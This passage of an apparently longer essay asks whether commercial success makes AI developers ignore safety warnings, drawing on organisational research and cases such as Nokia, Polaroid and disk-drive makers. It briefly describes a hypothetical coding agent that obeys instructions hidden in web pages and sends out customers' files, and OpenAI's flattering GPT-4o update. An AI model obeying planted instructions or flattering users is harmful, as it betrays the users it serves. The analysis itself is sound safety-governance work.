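More successful players kept more closely to the old strategy (an effect of 0.40), and players who kept to it had larger falls in profit (−0.74). Keeping to it meant continuing to increase advertising and sales staff at the old pace. The equivalent for an AI developer might be continuing to release more capable models every few months, which looks like constant change from outside.

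Success was almost uncorrelated with how much information players bought (0.04), but more successful players bought slightly less from critics (−0.18). That weak relationship rests on few purchases, since the average player bought about 1.3 reports from critics and 1.0 from supporters in the last five years of the game. The source of the reports was more closely related to persistence. Players who bought more from critics persisted less (−0.40), and those who bought more from supporters persisted more (0.44). Counting the reports a company's leaders read would therefore reveal little about how open they are, and it would be more useful to know who wrote them.

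At the end of the game, the researchers asked players whether the regulator had recently made decisions that affected the entire industry. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 5.3, so most players had noticed. Players who knew about the change were as likely to keep to their old strategy as those who did not.

The failure was therefore partly a failure to act, although players may also have misunderstood what the change meant. A player could know that the rules had changed without realising that advertising no longer paid. Players were also asked the question after the final results, when the change was easier to see than it had been during play. And because each player ran a company alone, no warning could get lost on its way to senior managers, as can happen in a real company.

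Success made the players more satisfied and surer of their strategy, but it also made them more confident in themselves and led them to set higher goals. When the researchers included these attitudes and the information players had bought, the remaining effect of success fell from 0.40 to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant. "Complacency" seems the wrong word, because the players were ambitious and pushed harder on a strategy that had stopped working. That description would fit an AI developer better than complacency would.

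The experiment cannot separate the effect of doing well from the effect of having been taught, because the researchers made some players successful by telling them more about how to win under the old conditions. Those players may have kept to the old strategy because they had learned it from a source they trusted, whatever their results. Past success in real companies often comes with similar lessons, though.

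Audia and colleagues noted that executives, who are older and more experienced than students, might behave differently. They were also unsure whether the results from airlines and trucking would apply to high-technology industries, where changes are continuous and hard to anticipate. The second doubt matters more for frontier AI. Constant change might keep managers alert, but AI developers might also fail to notice that last year's precautions are out of date, because they have no equivalent of the known date on which the airlines' old rules ended.

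Research on employees partly tests the finding about critics. Anseel, Beatty and colleagues (2015), in *How Are We Doing After 30 Years?*, combined studies of when people ask for feedback on their work. People who often received positive feedback asked for more of it, and people who had been longer in their job or organisation asked for less. Praise alone does not seem to stop people asking, which fits the finding that the players still wanted as much information, but it is unclear whether the people who received praise were asking their critics or their friends. Time in charge may matter as well as success. *Unfinished business* links experience in the top job to weaker responses to poor results, but its evidence is indirect because it compares studies that measured experience with studies that did not.

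### Successful survivors that change too boldly

Some successful firms have the opposite problem and change too readily. Barnett and Pontikes (2008), in *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia*, asked why successful organisations often move in new directions and then fail. They argue that rival firms keep improving in response to one another, which makes the survivors well suited to their own market and therefore less suited to others. Their managers see a long record of winning and overestimate how well their company can change, so the companies for which a new market is most dangerous are the keenest to enter it.

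Barnett and Pontikes tested this with data on 2,602 American computer manufacturers. They measured a firm's history of competition in rival-years, so a firm that had faced 100 rivals a year for five years had 500. To separate recent from distant competition, they divided each year's count by the square root of the number of years since, so that rivals from four years ago counted half as much as last year's. They then looked at makers of midrange computers, which were smaller than mainframes, that moved into the new market for microcomputers. In simplified form, their model of failure in the new market was

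failure rate = baseline rate × exp(d·T)

where T is the number of rival-years the firm had survived in its old market. If d is above zero, a longer history of competition in midrange computers makes failure in microcomputers more likely. A similar model tested whether survivors of more competition, especially recent competition, were more likely to make the move. The evidence supported both predictions.

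This does not directly contradict the airline study, because the two studies define success and change differently. Barnett and Pontikes treat success as surviving against rivals and look at entry into a new market. Audia and colleagues treat it as earning more than the rest of the industry and look at the stability of operating ratios. In both studies, managers with a good record trust it too much. But the computer study fits frontier AI poorly in one respect. The average midrange firm in its market-entry data had about 500 rival-years behind it, while a developer that had faced five serious rivals for five years would have 25.

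Together, the two studies expose a problem in premise 2. If staying put and leaping into something new both count as evidence that success makes managers overconfident, then nothing a successful firm does could count against it. The premise has to specify what the firm keeps the same. For AI developers, the sensible answer is their precautions. Suppose a developer that has sold a chatbot for years launches an agent that can move customers' money, and tests it the way it tested the chatbot. The developer has made a bold change to its product while keeping its safety practice the same. A successful developer that changed its testing as quickly as its products would be evidence against the premise, as would a struggling one that did not.

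### Failure narrows attention too

*Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) argues that threats make people, groups and organisations rigid. Under threat, people take in less information from fewer sources, control moves to a few people near the top, and the organisation falls back on what it has learned to do best. If this is right, an AI developer running out of money might hear its critics no better than a rich one. It might well hear them worse, because its leaders would be under pressure and junior staff would have less say.

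Staw and colleagues predict that a group will unite behind its leaders and play down disagreement when it blames an outside threat and thinks it can win. If it blames its own failings or expects to lose, they predict that dissent will appear and its leaders will lose control. A developer that blamed a bad quarter on a rival's launch would therefore become less open to critics, while one that blamed its own product might become more open. An old response may still be right if conditions change only slightly, but rigidity does the most damage when conditions change radically and old lessons no longer apply.

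Staw and colleagues based their argument on earlier research and collected no new data, and much of their evidence about individuals came from the 1940s and 1950s. More than forty years later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, found that researchers had used the theory widely but developed it little, and had not yet worked out which threats produce rigidity or under what circumstances. The theory has some support from *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, which tested it alongside prospect theory and found that threats had the predicted effects on what organisations did, but opportunities did not. The reviews of performance feedback likewise found that trouble had more predictable effects than good fortune.

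Threat rigidity and problemistic search seem to make opposite predictions about a firm that is doing badly. Which one applies may depend on how badly it is doing. *Unfinished business* reports a suggestion by Pino Audia and Henrich Greve that, as results worsen, managers may stop comparing them with their aspiration level and start worrying about survival. A firm that has just missed its target might then look for new ideas, while one close to bankruptcy might hold on to what it knows. Managers may also judge poor results kindly to protect their pride, and so see little reason to act.

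Growth can put a firm under strain. In *Managerial autism*, Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues used threat-rigidity theory to study Australian firms that grew rapidly between 2005 and 2010, a period that included the global financial crisis. These firms were under internal stress, often of a positive kind, that was largely independent of outside events. An AI developer may be short of people and chips, and afraid of falling behind, in the same quarter that its revenue doubles. If it then ignored a warning, its success and the threat from its rivals would both be plausible explanations, and its financial accounts would not show which was right.

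### Whether successful chief executives look around less

Daft, Sormunen and Parks (1988), in *Chief executive scanning, environmental characteristics, and company performance*, interviewed the chief executives of 50 manufacturing companies about how they scanned, or kept watch on, six parts of their surroundings. When those surroundings seemed uncertain, the heads of high-performing companies scanned more often and more broadly than the heads of low-performing ones. This is evidence against the idea that success makes managers pay less attention to the world outside their firms.

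This is evidence against the strong form of premise 2, in which success stops leaders from looking. It is weaker evidence against the modest form, in which success makes them a little less watchful, because good scanning may have produced the good results. A chief executive who watched customers closely in the early years would tend to end up running a high performer, even if success later reduced that attention somewhat. The study also relied on executives' accounts of their own habits, and few would tell an interviewer that they had stopped paying attention.

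Where the executives looked matters at least as much as how much they looked. Daft and colleagues found that the executives felt more uncertain about customers, competitors and the economy than about technology, regulation or social and cultural change, and that they scanned most where they felt most uncertain. For an AI developer, evidence of danger is likely to come from technology, and from the regulators and members of the public who react to it. A chief executive could scan a lot by this study's standards and still spend little time on any of these sources. AI executives in 2026 surely worry more about technology than manufacturing executives did in the 1980s, but much of that worry may be about whether a rival's model is better than theirs.

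Garg, Walters and Priem (2003), in *Chief executive scanning emphases, environmental dynamism, and manufacturing firm performance*, wrote that chief executives have to divide limited time between watching the outside world and watching their own firm. They argued that the heads of high-performing firms shift their attention according to how fast they think their surroundings are changing. That perception may be wrong, since a leader may be judging the pace of change by sales.

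### A narrower premise

Premise 2 fits this evidence better if it is restated as follows: success makes decision-makers more confident that their present course is working, so they need a stronger warning before they leave it. This does not imply that successful firms notice less. If the restated premise is right, then when a successful developer misses a shift, someone inside the company will usually have known about the change, and the failure will have come later, when people judged what it meant or decided what to do. The premise would be weaker if most misses involved information that nobody in the company had seen.

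Even the narrower premise doesn't settle how successful firms compare with unsuccessful ones. A developer that is short of money may be more willing to change, but it will be looking for money and may gamble or shut out dissent in the process. The worst position for safety might be when leaders have just missed a target after years of success, because they would be confident in their methods and under pressure to hurry. This is a guess, since none of these studies tested that combination, but the combination is close to OpenAI's position in autumn 2026.

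OpenAI's autumn of little or no growth is also a harder test to interpret than it first seemed, because managers worried about growth would have been open mainly to ideas about growth. Even if safety critics inside the company gained no influence that autumn, success might still have been the reason managers ignored them before.

Audia and colleagues suggested that executives of successful firms seek out their critics and check what they hear against other sources, since critics are often wrong. They also suggested giving managers a new goal that the firm is not yet meeting. Boeing's executives did this in the 1990s. Boeing had the largest share of the aircraft market, so they began to track the share of planes in airlines' fleets that were new. By that measure, an old Boeing still in service was a competitor. High prices were the main reason airlines put off buying new planes, so the company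 had a new motive to cut its costs.

An AI developer could set a similar goal for safety, such as fixing every serious fault within 30 days of finding it. Its leaders would then have a goal they could miss even after a record quarter. But Boeing's new goal was still about selling aircraft, and missing it would have cost the company money. A safety goal would start a search only if leaders minded missing it about as much as missing a sales target.

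## How firms direct the attention of their decision-makers

A safety goal can change what a developer does only if its leaders spend time on it. Premise 3 is that a firm's structure directs its decision-makers' attention to whatever the firm rewards. This premise is based on the attention-based view, the theory that what a firm does depends on how its structure directs that attention. Ocasio (1997) developed the theory in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* from Herbert Simon's argument that people in organisations can't consider everything, so the organisation's structure partly determines what they consider.

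### Three principles and seven parts

Ocasio defined attention broadly, to include noticing something, interpreting it, and spending time and effort on it. People attend to issues (problems, opportunities and threats) and to answers (the courses of action they could take). A manager who reads a warning and does nothing more has given it little attention in this sense.

The theory has three principles.

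1. Focus of attention: decision-makers can attend to only a few issues and answers at once, and what they do depends on which ones. Routine work is a partial exception, because people do it without thinking, as an experienced driver changes gear. Habits of this kind save effort but are hard to alter.
2. Situated attention: what people attend to depends more on their situation than on their character. Ocasio's main evidence was a set of experiments on littering by Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People dropped less litter in clean places than in dirty ones, and even less where a single piece of litter was lying. That one piece seems to have reminded them of the norm against littering.
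3. Structural distribution of attention: a firm's rules, resources and relationships determine who meets which issues, and where.

If the second principle is right, replacing a careless manager with a careful one may achieve little when the new manager goes to the same meetings with the same agenda.

The table lists the main parts of the model. Ocasio called the last four "attention structures".

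| Part | Meaning | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | The categories people use to sort problems, opportunities and threats | "Security flaw", "unhappy customer" |
| Answers | The courses of action people already have in mind | Fix the fault, add a warning, delay the launch |
| Channels | The actual meetings, reports and procedures where people attend to things | A weekly launch meeting |
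| Rules of the game | Formal and informal principles about how to do the work and get ahead | Managers promote people whose products ship |
| Players | People with enough influence to shape what others attend to | The chief executive, a very large customer |
| Structural positions | Jobs, and how they relate to other jobs | A head of safety who reports to the head of research |
| Resources | Money, people, equipment and skills | A team that can run 10,000 tests overnight |

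A player can be someone outside the group that makes a decision. Ocasio's example was a chief executive who influences the committee that sets executive pay without sitting on it.

Rules of the game can also make a successful firm watch for change. Microsoft was very successful when Netscape took an early lead in internet software in the 1990s, yet it responded quickly. Ocasio traced this response to Bill Gates's rule that Microsoft's greatest challenge was to be the first in its industry to exploit each new shift in technology. IBM's misjudgement of the personal computer had shown what could happen to a firm that failed to do this. Success therefore doesn't have to turn a firm's attention away from a changing environment, although the change Microsoft watched for threatened its own sales.

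### One warning from arrival to decision

Suppose an outside researcher tells a developer that its coding agent obeys instructions hidden in web pages, so a stranger could make it send out a customer's files. In Ocasio's model, the report might lead to a decision as follows.

1. The email arrives on a Monday with several hundred others. Someone has to pick it out.
2. An employee enters it in the company's fault-tracking system, which has categories for crashes, slow responses and security flaws. None of them quite fits, so she files it under "unexpected output".
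3. The category sends it to the weekly product meeting, where it is item 11 of 12. The meeting lasts 45 minutes, and the first ten items take 40.
4. The people present rank it against the other items. The company judges them on new users and launch dates, so a fault that no customer has complained about seems minor.
5. The head of security would have seen the danger, but she is at another meeting.
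6. The group interprets the report as a problem of careless users. This is partly because it has an answer ready for careless users, which is a warning message.
7. The company adds the message, and the agent stays on sale.
8. The decision becomes part of the environment for later ones. When a similar report arrives in March, an employee notes that the company has already dealt with the problem.

Nobody in this example hid anything or decided the danger was worth accepting. Sociologists use the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's divisions can keep information from people who need it.

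The same report might have stopped sales that afternoon if it had been item 2 on the agenda and the head of security had been present. Ocasio argued that small differences in channels can change what a firm does. This is encouraging for anyone designing a launch procedure, but it makes firms hard to predict, because outsiders rarely know the order of the agenda.

### Which events the chemical industry noticed

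Hoffman and Ocasio (2001), in *Not All Events Are Attended Equally*, asked why the US chemical industry took up some environmental events and ignored others. They compared four pairs of similar events. One pair, for example, was two tanker accidents that each spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. They counted articles in the trade magazine *Chemical Week* to measure the industry's attention, and used two newspapers to measure outsiders' attention. The table shows the number of articles in the first year after each event.

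| Event | *Chemical Week* | *New York Times* | *Wall Street Journal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Silent Spring*, a book on the dangers of pesticides, 1962 | 10 | 21 | 4 |
| *The Limits to Growth*, a book forecasting global collapse, 1972 | 1 | 14 | 3 |
| Fire on the polluted Cuyahoga River, 1969 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Health hazard declared at Love Canal, 1978 | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| First Earth Day, 1970 | 3 | 31 | 5 |
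| Earth Day anniversary, 1990 | 6 | 33 | 2 |
| *Burmah Agate* oil spill, 1979 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | 2 | 124 | 108 |

The amount of outside coverage doesn't explain how much the trade magazine covered each subject. The two newspapers ran 232 articles on the *Exxon Valdez* spill and 25 on *Silent Spring*, but the trade magazine ran five times as many articles on the book as on the spill.

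Hoffman and Ocasio concluded that an event got the chemical industry's attention if outsiders held the industry responsible or insiders worried about its image. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, newspapers could name the Hooker company, which had buried 21,800 tons of chemical waste there. When oily waste caught fire on the Cuyahoga River, the Cleveland paper treated it as an embarrassment to the city and named no company. Nobody blamed chemical makers for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, but their products were supposed to break up the oil, so their reputation for solving problems was at stake.

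Only *Silent Spring* and Love Canal held the chemical industry's attention for long. In both cases, outsiders disagreed with the industry about what the event meant, and the outsiders' view contradicted how people in the industry saw themselves. Chemical makers could dismiss the students who protested on the first Earth Day as political and uninformed, but they found it harder to dismiss scientists because they regarded their own work as scientific progress.

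Attention to criticism didn't always mean taking it seriously. Monsanto published a parody of *Silent Spring*, and another company assigned a leading scientist to defend pesticides in public. *Chemical Week*'s first editorial on Love Canal defended Hooker, though within three months the magazine had started a monthly section on waste disposal. Counting articles or safety meetings doesn't distinguish work on a danger from work on the public reaction to it.

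The evidence for this explanation is thin. Hoffman and Ocasio drew it from these eight events, so the same events can't test it. The difference between some attention and none was sometimes only one or two articles. Their only evidence of what insiders thought about the industry's image also came from the articles they were counting as attention.

If the explanation is right, though, firms are less likely to heed early warnings, because outsiders usually assign blame only after someone has been hurt. Concern about its image can make a firm pay attention sooner, and may be why Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. But a danger that nobody yet connects with AI companies, like the burning river, might get no attention.

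### Outside contacts and weak signs

Managers may hear of a change sooner if they know people unlike themselves. Maula, Keil and Zahra (2013), in *Top Management's Attention to Discontinuous Technological Change*, followed established firms in four sectors of information and communications technology. New technologies in these sectors often came from start-ups backed by venture capital. Some established firms also invested in start-ups, often alongside professional venture capitalists. Top managers were much more likely to attend to the new technology in good time if their firms invested alongside high-status venture capitalists. Maula and colleagues also expected alliances with similar companies to draw managers' attention away from such changes.

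A developer could apply this by giving respected outside safety researchers regular contact with its top managers. This would help most after a period of success, when managers may seek out critics less, as Audia and colleagues found in their business game. But managers have a commercial reason to listen to a venture capitalist, who brings news of opportunities and the chance to invest in them, whereas a safety researcher often brings news that would cost money to act on. Managers who were already watching new technology may also have been the ones who chose to invest with venture capitalists, in which case the contact had less effect than it seems.

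A firm with good contacts can still miss signs of danger if the people inside it attend to different things. In *Attentional Triangulation*, Rerup (2009) used qualitative evidence collected over time to study a crisis at Novo Nordisk, a world leader in diabetes care. He found that people at different levels of the company paid uneven attention to the same issues. The company failed to attend coherently to weak signs of danger, so the crisis came as a surprise.

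Rerup's term "attentional triangulation" refers to three qualities of attention working together. Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*, define them as follows.

- Stability is sustained focus on an issue.
- Vividness is a rich understanding of it.
- Coherence is agreement in what different people attend to.

An AI developer could have the first two without the third. Its safety team might follow one worrying behaviour for a year and understand it well, while the people planning the next launch consider it a minor fault.

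The Novo Nordisk case shows that a leading firm can miss weak signs, but one case can't show that leading firms miss more of them than other firms do. Joseph and colleagues describe a broader study of American banks from 2002 to 2010. Banks whose top managers attended closely and consistently to relevant issues were better able to reduce their property lending in response to the housing crisis. Some banks therefore handled the same change better than others, so missing it wasn't inevitable.

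### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. It also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published in May 2025, explains what happened.

The company had combined several changes that had each looked useful separately. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. Users often prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

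Before launch, the company had the following evidence.

| Source | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, which the company runs on a model before users see it | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| Trials with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers, who talk to each new model | Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style |
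| Tests for sycophancy | The launch process had none |

OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as users becoming emotionally reliant on a model. That work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of its testers' impressions, even though the tests and user trials looked good. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

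The user trial was poor evidence on this question. User ratings had helped make the model flattering, and user approval then seemed to show that it was good. Although such a trial can reveal that people dislike a model, it can't easily detect when they like it for a bad reason. The expert testers were a more independent check, though they had only impressions to offer.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

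This warning failed mainly at interpreting, one of the four stages at which a warning can fail. Noticing and escalating worked at least in part, since the testers' concern reached the decision-makers. But nobody had identified the problem as sycophancy, and the decision-makers were comparing clear numbers in favour of the launch with a vague sense that something was off. By the test set out earlier, the company missed the danger more than it accepted it, because it already had information that should have raised its estimate of that danger.

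Ocasio's model describes the episode well. Knowledge about sycophancy existed in one part of the company, while the decision took place in another. The launch process had a place for test scores and user approval but no category for flattery. OpenAI's changes afterwards were mostly to these arrangements:

- Problems with a model's behaviour can now block a launch even if the numbers look good.
- Someone must explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch.
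- Hands-on testing counts for more.
- Some users can volunteer to try new versions early and comment on them.
- The company planned better offline tests and user trials, and began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

In Ocasio's terms, the first change alters the rules of the game, the volunteer scheme adds a channel, and the sycophancy tests give staff a new issue to look for.

The episode supports premise 3, because a company that depends on users' approval based its decision on that approval. It's less clear that commercial success was responsible. A small charity with a chatbot might also trust good numbers over a colleague's hunch, and might take longer than four days to find its mistake. The account also comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in describing the episode as an honest error that it had since corrected. Outsiders have little evidence of how much a rival's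 plans or a launch date influenced the decision.

### What growth does to attention

As a firm grows, its leaders have more to attend to but no more hours in the week. If a developer's top committee meets for four hours a week and divides that time equally among products, growing from 8 products to 24 cuts the time for each from 30 minutes to 10.

The number of possible interactions between products grows faster than the number of products. Eight products make 28 possible pairs, and 24 make 276. Some dangers appear only in combination, as happened when OpenAI combined changes that had each looked useful. A developer that carefully reviews each product on its own could still have nobody checking how pairs of products interact.

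More products also require more meetings, and people can't attend two at once. In Ocasio's model, whether someone takes part in a decision depends partly on what else they have to do. If a growing company invites its few safety experts to every launch review, they'll miss some and prepare badly for others.

Firms usually deal with growth by dividing up the work. In *Attention and organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien describe a model by Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos in which each employee sees one part of the environment and has to tell the others about it. If attention is scarce, these messages often fail to get through. Even though everyone wants the same thing, an employee who sees that conditions have changed may then do better by following the standard procedure, because colleagues expect it and will act accordingly. The firm then behaves as if nothing had changed. In this model, dividing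 the work more finely makes the organisation more rigid.

Metrics also direct attention. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when employees have several tasks, paying more for one draws their attention away from the others. If an AI developer pays product managers a bonus for new users, they'll have less time for safety, even if nobody tells them to neglect it. Adding a safety metric could help, but employees may then focus on whatever it counts. A target for the number of faults fixed, for example, would encourage them to fix small faults rather than a serious one that takes months.

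Meeting its financial goals may not free a company's attention for safety. Henrich Greve's study of insurance companies, cited by Jonaityte and Warglien, found that firms could turn their attention to becoming larger once they had met their profit goals. If AI developers behave similarly, after a good year they would turn to the next commercial goal. This is one of the few findings in this research that link success to a change in what managers attend to, but insurers face very different risks from AI developers.

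A growing firm can also afford to employ people whose whole job is to look for danger. A company of several thousand can have a team that studies flattery full time, while a company of ten is unlikely to employ anyone to do it. Ocasio stressed that specialised jobs let firms follow parts of the environment that everyone else ignores. But other employees may stop looking for danger because safety is now someone else's job. Specialists also tend to see their own part of a problem. Simon and DeWitt Dearborn found in 1958 that executives reading about a business situation picked out what related to their own department.

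These two effects of growth apply at different stages. Suppose a developer has 10 safety researchers, each of whom writes up one serious concern a quarter, and its top committee can consider 20 a quarter, so it considers them all. If the company hires 90 more researchers, it will have 100 concerns a quarter, and the committee will consider 20. The company is then safer in one respect, because it deals with twice as many dangers as before. But it also has 80 written warnings that its leaders have never discussed, and one of them may turn out to describe the cause of a later accident.

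A rich developer might notice more dangers than a poor one and still have more warnings on file that it failed to act on. Counting those warnings would make it look worse than a company that never looked for dangers. It would be fairer to compare the share of existing dangers that each company dealt with, but that is much harder to find out.

Delegation can relieve the top committee if people below it have the authority to stop a launch. AI may also help. Joseph and colleagues suggest that it could overcome some human limits on attention, though they leave open whether it would make attention easier to sustain. An AI system that reads every test log would mostly help a firm notice problems, and leaders would still have to decide which findings justified delaying a launch.

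### Can the theory be wrong?

The attention-based view can seem to explain any result, because whether or not a firm responds to a warning, an analyst can attribute the outcome to how well the firm's channels directed attention. Ocasio considered the theory's ability to explain both stability and change an advantage, but he also said that its mechanisms were very general and that the theory was at an early stage.

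Later research has only partly solved this problem. Brielmaier and Friesl (2022), in *The attention-based view*, reviewed 173 articles and compared the theory to a "passe-partout", or master key, because researchers could use the parts they liked and ignore the others. Many had studied the structure of firms, but few had studied the particular situations in which managers attend to things, such as a board meeting where they would either act on a warning about an AI model or overlook it.

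An investigator could test the theory by reading a developer's launch procedure and predicting which kinds of danger it would miss, before learning which ones it had missed. For OpenAI in early 2025, a reasonable prediction would have been that the procedure would miss harm that users enjoy and that no launch test measures. That doesn't count as a successful prediction because it is made in hindsight, but the same exercise would be informative for a procedure in use today.

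Attention is also hard to measure. Researchers often count words in annual reports or in executives' calls with investors. These counts may work for new products, which executives have little reason to hide, but they work badly for safety. A developer can mention safety often because it's working on the problem, because its lawyers advise it to, or because customers like to hear about it. Joseph and colleagues still call for new ways to measure attention and to establish what it causes. They expect language models to help analyse texts, but better analysis of public statements won't show what happened in private meetings.

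Even a good measure may leave the cause unclear. Brielmaier and Friesl cite, for example, research linking diverse top management to different patterns of attention and different results. A change in a firm's direction could have produced both the new managers and the new results. If an AI developer hired a head of safety and then delayed more launches, the hiring might have caused the delays, or its leaders might have become worried and decided on both. Jonaityte and Warglien recommend laboratory experiments, in which researchers could vary what each person sees and how people are paid. These would show causes more clearly, but in much simpler organisations.

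The strongest objection to the argument about commercial success is that all firms are selective about what they attend to. The leaders of a developer close to bankruptcy also have limited time, and would probably focus on cash. Joseph and colleagues reject the idea that an organisation has a fixed quantity of attention, since it can spread the work across people and channels. A rich company can afford more of both. Selectivity can even be useful. Jonaityte and Warglien point out that people who consider only a few features of their surroundings may learn faster, at least in the short run, although they may lose that advantage when the features that matter change.

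The theory is therefore better at explaining which warnings a developer is likely to miss than whether a richer developer misses more of them. It suggests that developers will neglect warnings that fit no existing category, affect no figure the company tracks, or come from people with no role in the decision. Connecting this neglect with success would require showing that rising revenue made a company's leaders less willing to act on similarly serious warnings. The most useful evidence would be one developer's launch records from before and after a period of fast growth, including the safety concerns that reached its leaders and the launches they delayed as a result.

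## What the failures of established firms show

Launch records of that kind are private, but researchers have reconstructed similar decisions at older companies that led their industries and then lost their lead. They call such companies incumbents, meaning firms that already hold a strong market position when a new technology or rival arrives. King and Baatartogtokh (2015) gave a market share above 5% as an example of a strong position in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. OpenAI and Anthropic surely qualify, although OpenAI was founded only in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

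Earlier research summarised by Macher and Richman (2004) found that newcomers win most contests over radically new technology, even though incumbents have more money and experience. Kaplan and Henderson (2005) found many plausible but often conflicting explanations for this, and no comprehensive theory. Studies of disk drives, Polaroid and Nokia each give a different explanation.

### Customers who steer investment

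In *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, Christensen and Bower (1996) studied why disk drive makers that had seemed well managed lost their lead when the technology changed. The established firms were good at developing what their customers wanted, but they failed to develop simpler drives that were at first useful only in new markets. Christensen and Bower explained this by combining resource dependence with a theory of how projects inside a firm compete for money and staff.

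1. Engineers at an established firm build a new kind of product.
2. The firm shows it to its main customers, who have no use for it.
3. Managers prefer to back projects that powerful customers want, so the new product gets little money and few people.
4. New firms sell it in a small market that the established firm doesn't serve.
5. The technology improves faster than customers' needs grow. Eventually the new product is good enough for the established firm's customers, and the new firms take them.

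Shortform's *Case Studies in Innovation*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of Seagate, which introduced the 5.25-inch drive. In 1985 Seagate showed a 3.5-inch prototype to customers who made desktop computers. They weren't interested, so Seagate's executives ended the project, doubting that it would earn enough. Another company, Conner, then sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers, who needed something small and light. Seagate revived its project after Conner had begun selling.

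Seagate knew about the technology because its own engineers had built it, and the decision reached its top executives. They misinterpreted their current customers' lack of interest as evidence about the whole market. In Christensen and Bower's general account, the failure is often a failure to act. A project that has no customers yet will languish for lack of support even if nobody rejects it.

Customers can have this effect even when the firm doesn't consult them. In 2004 Motorola reorganised itself around its chief executive's plan to make phones, home equipment and cars work together. Its phone division sold to telecom operators, and the division's managers worried that the operators would object to a phone that bypassed their networks by connecting through a home modem. Ocasio and Joseph (2018) report in *The Attention-Based View of Great Strategies* that Motorola never managed to connect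 its own products properly, while Apple developed the iPhone from similar ideas.

### Old beliefs at Polaroid

Polaroid made instant cameras and earned its profit mainly from the film. It developed digital imaging technology, but its senior managers kept their old belief about how the company made money, even though digital cameras use no film. In their case study *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) argued that managers' beliefs guided which new abilities the company looked for, and therefore which ones it developed. A company like this can become good at a new technology without learning how to make money from it.

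Polaroid noticed the shift to digital imaging and spent money on it, but misinterpreted what it meant. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by relying on an old belief about what makes its product safe. OpenAI's focus on malicious users before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o may be a mild example.

### Fear between ranks at Nokia

At the end of 2007, Nokia made half of all smartphones sold worldwide. By 2010 its share had fallen to 34%, and it later left the mobile phone business. For *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), Vuori and Huy conducted 76 interviews with Nokia's managers and engineers and with outside experts to find out why.

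Nokia's leaders were aware of the iPhone. One manager said the company knew about it roughly a year before the launch and had fairly good specifications. When a market review showed that Nokia had no touch screens in development, the chief executive forwarded the warning to his subordinates with the words "Please take action on this". A cycle of problems followed.

1. Top managers were afraid of competitors and shareholders. They demanded new phones quickly but did not fully explain how serious the threat was. One said that he couldn't publicly call Nokia's operating system, Symbian, inferior because he feared for its sales.
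2. Middle managers were afraid of their superiors, some of whom had a reputation for shouting at people. They promised dates that they privately doubted and left out bad news. One remembered a supervisor telling staff to move the points on a chart to make the results look better.
3. The top managers had no software experts among them and could not check what they heard. They believed that phones were a month or two from completion when the phones eventually came out one or two years late.
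4. Because the end always seemed close, the top managers never began improvements that would have taken six months.
5. The phones fell further behind, and the top managers pressed harder.

Nokia's main failure was therefore in escalation. Top managers had heard about the threat from Apple, but not that Nokia was failing to build a response. This differs from what the theory of threat rigidity would predict, because their problem was more a lack of unwelcome evidence than a refusal to accept it.

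Commercial success contributed in two ways. Nokia's old keyboard phones sold so well that some people asked why it should make touch-screen phones at all, and good results calmed middle managers' fears about competitors. Nokia's prestige also made its jobs hard to give up. Many middle managers lived in Finland, where few other employers offered similar jobs, so they had a lot to lose by annoying a superior. A few who had already made their money or reputation spoke more freely, but others dismissed their views.

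Most of this evidence is memories collected at least two years after the events, from people who may have preferred to blame their own mistakes on frightening bosses. Vuori and Huy compared accounts from different ranks and checked some of them against internal documents. They also sent a summary of their findings to 331 people who were managers at the time. Only 37 replied, and 34 of those confirmed the main points, but people who disagreed may not have bothered to answer.

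Fear also can't be the whole explanation. Vuori and Huy acknowledge that Steve Jobs frightened his staff at Apple too, but suggest that he was harder to mislead because he was closely involved with the technology. If so, bad news is most likely to stay hidden when staff are afraid to report it and leaders can't find it for themselves.

### Money without new habits

In *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), Clark Gilbert examined how newspapers responded to the internet. He distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change where a firm puts its money and people, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how the firm uses them. Gilbert found that when managers saw the internet as a threat, they committed resources to it but held more firmly to their existing routines. For example, a newspaper could pay for a large online staff but have them copy the printed pages onto a screen. This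 kind of failure to act is hard to spot because the firm has spent money on a response.

In *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change* (2021), König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl repeated the study with book retailers and telecom companies and found "important anomalies". Managers who expected a loss did commit resources, but only when they felt moderate control over the situation. Those who expected a gain could also commit resources if they felt in control, according to ESCP's digest of the research, *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*.

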